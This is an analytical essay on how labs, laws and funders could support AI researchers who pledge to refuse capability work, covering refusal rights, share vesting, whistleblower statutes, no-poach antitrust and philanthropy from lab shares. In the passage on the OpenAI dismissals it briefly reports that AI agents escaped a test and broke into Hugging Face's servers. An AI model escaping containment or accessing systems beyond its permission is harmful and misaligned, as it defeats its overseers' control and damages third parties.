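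A lab could give its researchers a right to refuse capability work, similar to one that exists in medicine. Since 1973, US law has barred many federally funded hospitals from punishing staff who refuse to help with abortions or sterilisations. A hospital can usually cope with a refusal because a colleague can take over. A lab could also cope if 2% of its researchers refused capability work, but if 40% did, it would struggle to train competitive models and would probably abolish the right. The right is therefore easiest to keep when too few researchers use it to slow AI much.

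A manager can also respect the right and still penalize a researcher for using it. If her yearly stock award falls from $800,000 to $300,000 after she transfers, she loses $500,000 a year without leaving the company. A useful policy would hold her pay steady for a year or two after the move and let her take complaints to someone outside her team.

American law requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless this would impose substantial costs, and federal regulators extend this protection to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A researcher could try to use this rule, but her objection may rest on a forecast about what AI will do, which a court might not treat as a belief of this kind. The lab could also argue that it can't reasonably employ a researcher who refuses to do its main work.

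Governments can help people who have already quit. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, made sheet steel until his employer closed the department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. All the other openings he found also involved weapons, so he resigned. The state denied him unemployment benefits, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that he was entitled to them. The ruling depended on his religion, though, and the benefits would replace little of the pay of someone leaving a lab. California's maximum unemployment benefit in 2025 was $450 a week, while a researcher on $1 million a year earns about $19,000 a week.

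### Keeping shares after a resignation

A lab could also let a researcher's shares keep vesting for a year after she resigns to keep a pledge. Many senior executives have a similar arrangement. If they resign for "good reason", such as a pay cut or a forced move to another city, their contracts treat them as if they had been dismissed, and some of their unvested shares vest. No lab seems to count a moral objection as a good reason. The closest thing researchers have is what Curi described as favourable vesting schedules, which labs give the most sought-after people as a perk. These reduce what a researcher forfeits by leaving for any reason.

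The clause could be expensive. Halfway through the $4 million grant in the earlier example, after the share price had tripled, another year of vesting was worth $3 million. An employee leaving out of tiredness or boredom would have a financial reason to claim a moral objection. The lab could try to limit the money to people who don't join a competitor, but California's courts generally won't enforce terms that punish someone for doing so. In 1965 the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce such a term in a pension plan. So a Californian lab might have to pay $3 million to someone who starts at Google the next month.

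British law allows such terms more readily. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some British staff on noncompete agreements lasting up to a year and kept paying them during that time. DeepMind wanted to keep its knowledge from rivals, and several of the people affected were unhappy about missing a year of a fast-moving field. The practice kept people out of capability work, and it shows that a lab can afford to keep a researcher idle on full pay when it sees an advantage in doing so.

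### The dismissals at OpenAI

A pledger who stays at a lab also needs to know that she won't lose her job for speaking up or refusing work. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy that forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The open letter that Daniel Kokotajlo signed that June, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full, asked for more. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter and the policies cover what an employee says about risk, but none of them gives her a right to decline work.

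At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a "thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI denied that their safety concerns or outspokenness played any part, and said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

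The researchers gave a different account. In July some of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

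In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a press leak. They argued that if conduct can be normal one month and grounds for dismissal the next, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three also feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

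Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have strict written rules about sensitive information while its staff, with their managers' knowledge, follow them loosely. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about security. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

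None of these four people lost a job for refusing capability work, so we can't tell from their cases how OpenAI would treat someone who refused it. The cases still show why a promise of no retaliation may not protect a pledger much. The lab decides whether the promise applies, and it can nearly always give another reason for dismissing her. Suppose she has $6 million in unvested shares and thinks that refusing openly would raise her chance of dismissal this year from 2% to 12%. Refusing would add $600,000 to her expected loss, which is not far below the pay cut she would take by resigning. A lab could remove most of this fear by letting an outside arbitrator rule on disputed dismissals and keeping the shares vesting until the ruling.

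### What whistleblower laws cover

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of public companies who report suspected fraud. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers people who report securities violations to the SEC, including violations at private companies, and they can receive 10% to 30% of large penalties.

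Neither law does much to help an employee who fears that AI is dangerous. Nolan (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who repeats that warning isn't reporting a fraud. She might have a case if she could show that the company had lied to investors about a specific test.

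In 2025 California passed a law aimed at this gap, SB 53. It protects employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The activities don't have to be illegal. But as enacted, the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out many of the people who train the models. It also limits who may receive the report. Permitted recipients include the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

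A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover more people, including those who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and would stop employers from making staff sign these rights away.

All of these whistleblower laws will probably not help a researcher whose lab fires her for keeping a pledge not to do capability work. They protect employees who report something, whereas her pledge requires her to refuse work. California does protect employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but training a more capable model is legal.

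### Why labs don't go first

A lab that let many of its researchers stop capability work would fall behind labs that didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow AI development by itself and will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Bengio says he hears two more arguments from the industry. One is that the United States must automate AI research before China does, and the other is that each American company thinks only it would use the result morally.

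Bengio rejects both, because he thinks neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such systems safely. The second argument is also suspicious because every lab can make it and at most one can be right. The fear of China is harder to answer, but it is mainly a reason for a lab not to stop. It is a much weaker reason for refusing to let 20 researchers out of 1,000 move to safety work.

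Competition can also push labs to offer better terms. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies have to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top on safety", and it could start one here by writing a right to transfer into its contracts. If that attracted good researchers from OpenAI, OpenAI would have a reason to copy it.

Labs can't solve the problem by agreeing not to hire each other's pledgers. If OpenAI and Anthropic each promised not to hire researchers who had left the other to keep a restraint pledge, those researchers would no longer have to keep refusing the rival lab's offers, which might help them keep their word. But US competition law generally treats agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff like price-fixing, because they take away the rival offers that push up pay. In 2010 the Justice Department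 made Google, Apple, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar give up agreements not to approach one another's employees. Four of the companies paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by the workers.

A good motive probably wouldn't make the agreement legal. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, because under competition law an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

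Two companies can legally agree not to poach the staff they lend to a joint project, if the project needs that rule. Sports leagues can restrict how teams hire players largely because the players' unions bargain over the restrictions. Congress could also pass an exemption. A lab can choose not to recruit people who have signed a pledge, as long as it doesn't coordinate this with rivals, but it would give up good researchers whom those rivals could still hire.

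### Bengio's call and LawZero

Researchers who can't get these terms from a lab may have to leave. On 8 October 2026, Bengio wrote a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, urging those who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He asked people who stay to think honestly about whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity "towards the brink", but he didn't condemn them. He also wrote that groups such as his nonprofit, LawZero, are short of time and people.

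LawZero had much less money a year earlier. It started in June 2025 with $30 million and had raised just over $35 million by the time of a Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Bengio says he has a plan to add billions to the more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero (2026) announced that sum as up to 300 million Canadian dollars, so it may receive less. According to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, some of the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, so only part will go to salaries.

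A pledger considering a job at LawZero should also check whether the work would break her pledge. LawZero wants to build AI that is safe by design and won't scheme against its users, and Bengio says it is running its own race. If it succeeds, it will have built a capable system, and other companies may copy its methods. A pledge that excludes work like RLHF might exclude some of this work too, even though most people would call it safety research because of its purpose.

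### What $200 million would buy

The table shows how many years of one researcher's time $200 million would pay for at different prices.

| Yearly cost per researcher | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| $200,000 (assumed nonprofit salary) | 1,000 |
| $800,000 (that salary plus AI agents) | 250 |
| $1.5 million (OpenAI's average stock award in 2025) | 133 |
| $30 million (superstar pay) | Under 7 |

If LawZero tried to match OpenAI's average stock award, the money would cover about 27 people for five years, with nothing left for salaries, chips or offices. At the rates paid to superstar researchers, it would cover one person for less than seven years. OpenAI awarded about $200 million in stock every 12 days in 2025.

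So funders can't match the labs' pay for more than a few people. The figures are less discouraging if most pledgers don't need a match. The keeping condition gives the backing that a particular person needs, which is the cost of keeping her pledge minus her other reasons for keeping it:

B = Y + E + C − (1 − r)H − P

A hypothetical researcher has no shares to forfeit, but she faces a pay gap of $800,000 and would lose computing power that she values at $50,000. She would give up $1 million to prevent the harm of a year's capability work, and she values keeping her word at $100,000. If she thinks r is 0.56, as in the earlier example with AI agents, she needs $310,000 of backing. If she thinks it is 0.8, she needs $550,000. Each increase of 10 percentage points in her estimate of replaceability adds $100,000 a year to the backing she needs, so a funder might do as well to pay for good research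 on whether refusals matter.

### How much of the gap to close

Some people need no extra money to keep a pledge. Safety nonprofits already employ people who could earn more elsewhere, and the biologists Stern studied accepted offers about 25% lower in exchange for freedom to publish. Nobody has measured how much pay AI researchers would give up, so the numbers in the next example are invented.

Suppose 100 researchers earning $1 million a year at AI labs would consider leaving. Forty would leave for $200,000 a year, another 30 would need $400,000, another 20 would need $700,000, and the last ten would need their full lab pay. A funder who pays everyone the same salary would face these costs.

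| Salary offered | People who leave | Total yearly cost | Cost of each extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 40 | $8 million | $200,000 |
| $400,000 | 70 | $28 million | $667,000 |
| $700,000 | 90 | $63 million | $1.75 million |
| $1 million | 100 | $100 million | $3.7 million |

The last column rises steeply because a higher salary also goes to everyone who would have come for less. Spread over five years, $200 million is $40 million a year, enough for 70 people at $400,000 each with $12 million left for computing power. Closing half the gap for many people therefore makes more sense than closing all of it for a few, unless losing those few would delay a lab's model.

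The funder could save money by paying each person only what she needs, which would bring in all 100 for $44 million. But people would then have a reason to exaggerate what they need, and colleagues who did the same work for half the salary would be angry when they found out.

### Jobs, insurance, lawyers and chips

A pledger may care less about a higher salary than about still having one in ten years. A promise to refuse capability work for life can outlast several grants. A funder who invests a gift and spends 4% of it a year needs $5 million to support a permanent job at $200,000. With $200 million, the funder could endow 40 of these jobs or employ 200 people for five years at the same salary. Permanent jobs suit a lifelong pledge better, but a funder who believes AI systems will be dangerous within five years should hire the 200.

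Income insurance would cost much less because most people wouldn't claim. Suppose 1,000 lab employees sign up, 5% of them lose their jobs each year over a pledge, and each gets $200,000 while looking for work. The scheme would cost $10 million a year, or $10,000 a member. It would need a waiting period to prevent people who already planned to resign from joining the month before they left.

A conditional pledge would create a harder problem, because many members would claim at once. If 50 people at each of seven labs stopped work for three months, and the fund replaced half of a $1 million annual salary for each, it would owe about $44 million. Trade unions prepare for this by building up strike funds. The United Auto Workers had $825 million in its fund when it struck in 2023 and paid strikers $500 a week, which would replace less than 3% of a $1 million salary. No comparable fund for AI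 researchers seems to exist.

The nonprofit Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who took internal documents from Facebook in 2021, and a lab employee could go to a group like it before signing exit papers or speaking to the press. Funding of $10 million would pay for 20 serious employment cases if each cost $500,000. A well-funded defence might also discourage a lab from starting a case. Lawyers can do much less for someone lawfully dismissed for refusing to work, and the insurance would be worth more to her.

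Funders can pay for computing power too. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for safety research. The project, whose backers include Anthropic, offers free cloud computing as well as grants. Such support makes it easier to leave a university without going to a lab. But it runs out, and a researcher whose work depends on a large cluster may then consider lab jobs.

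### Paying people who joined first

Funders who pay former lab employees more than people who never worked at a lab may encourage students to join one. Suppose a nonprofit pays its researchers $200,000 a year but offers people who leave a lab $400,000 a year for five years. A student who works at a lab for one year before joining the nonprofit would earn an extra $1 million from the nonprofit, on top of her lab pay. She would also do a year of capability work that she might otherwise have refused.

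A funder can avoid this by paying for skill and current work, regardless of the person's last job. Former lab employees may still earn more because they know more, but the student gets no bonus just for having joined a lab. A funder can also limit special payments to people who were already at a lab when the funder announced them. This works only if students believe the funder won't repeat the offer, and a funder that pays one generation to leave will find it hard to refuse the next. Insurance is better in this respect because it covers losses without leaving anyone richer than colleagues who never joined a lab.

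A funder may also pay people to do what they would have done anyway. In the earlier example, a pledge had 50 signers but changed the behaviour of only three. If a funder gave all 50 an extra $100,000 a year, and those three needed the money to keep the pledge, it would spend $5 million a year, or about $1.7 million for each person it influenced. It could reasonably decide this was worth it, since the other 47 might do better research with less to worry about. But it shouldn't tell its donors that it had kept 50 people out of the labs.

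### When the lab raises its offer

Labs can outbid almost any funder, so funders can't win a bidding war for the most valuable researchers. If a nonprofit raises a researcher's salary to $400,000, a lab that wants her can offer $2 million, and she will then need more financial support than before to keep her pledge.

Funders may not have to match a lab's higher offer. A pledger who needs $310,000 of backing doesn't compare the two offers on money alone, and someone who already has $10 million may not care much about another $1 million. The higher offer also costs the lab more than one person's raise, because colleagues will ask for the same. If a lab with 1,000 researchers had to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to keep a few who were tempted to leave, it would spend an extra $100 million a year. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that, and the raise would make the job harder for the next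 pledger to refuse, so a funder shouldn't try to start a bidding war.

A funder also has little power to hold a researcher to her pledge once she accepts the lab's offer. California has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements since 1872, and its courts would probably also refuse to enforce a contract never to do capability work. The funder could stop paying her, but on the lab's salary she would hardly notice the loss.

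### Money from Anthropic's shares

The people with the most money to give to safety research include the founders and staff of a frontier lab. Anthropic's cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October, that 80% was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the offering price in November, it was worth $112 billion. One percent of that would pay 560 people $400,000 a year for five years.

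The promise isn't binding. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic calls it a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent in its prospectus, and the founders haven't decided how much to give, when, or to whom. They may also have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. The table compares the promise with the two other large sources of gifts that Canelakes describes, valuing each at the share price she used for it.

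| Source | Estimated value | Share price | Where it will go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cofounders' promise | $112 billion | $83 | Undecided |
| Staff pledges and company match | $76 billion | About $95 | Varies by donor |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | Undecided |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. An employee who pledged $1 million at the three-to-one rate could direct $4 million to charity, enough to pay two safety researchers $400,000 a year for five years. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that most of the scheme's money won't be available until the spring, and that safety groups will have to compete for it with charities working on poverty, global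 health and animal welfare.

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI's effects on the labour market. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. It hasn't said that it would pay researchers to leave AI companies, and it would be strange for it to pay them to leave Anthropic.

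### A funder that owns lab shares

Gifts like these tie a funder's budget to the success of a lab. If a nonprofit holds $1 billion in Anthropic shares and a wave of resignations halves the price, it loses $500 million just as more people need its help. Strict regulation of AI could have the same effect. The Public Benefit Fund is tied even more closely, because the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50%. At $83 a share, the fund's first 5% was worth about $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, to about $148 billion.

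A funder can avoid most of the problem by selling the shares as soon as it can and buying something unrelated to AI. Its income then no longer depends on whether Anthropic prospers, but it may still depend on the donor's goodwill, particularly when the donor can revoke the promise. A nonprofit that hopes for a founder's money in 2027 has a reason to avoid criticizing Anthropic in 2026.

The hope of money hasn't silenced everyone. Nolan found that prominent people in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic in the months before the listing, when the prospect of large gifts was already well known. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI and later helped found Guidelight AI Standards, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. But people who kept quiet to protect a grant wouldn't appear in her article, so we can't tell from it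 how many there were.

Founders may also prefer to pay for restraint at other labs. If an Anthropic cofounder pays 30 OpenAI researchers to give up capability work, Anthropic gains on OpenAI even if he is acting out of concern for safety. A fund could guard against this by offering the same terms to staff at every lab, including the donor's, and by having people the donor can't dismiss make the decisions.

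The tobacco industry has funded efforts to reduce smoking under both kinds of arrangement. A 1998 legal settlement forced American cigarette companies to fund an independent foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, which ran aggressive campaigns against them. In 2017 Philip Morris International volunteered about $80 million a year for a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the World Health Organization refused to work with. Both foundations were funded by cigarette money, but the companies could not take back what the settlement had made them pay.
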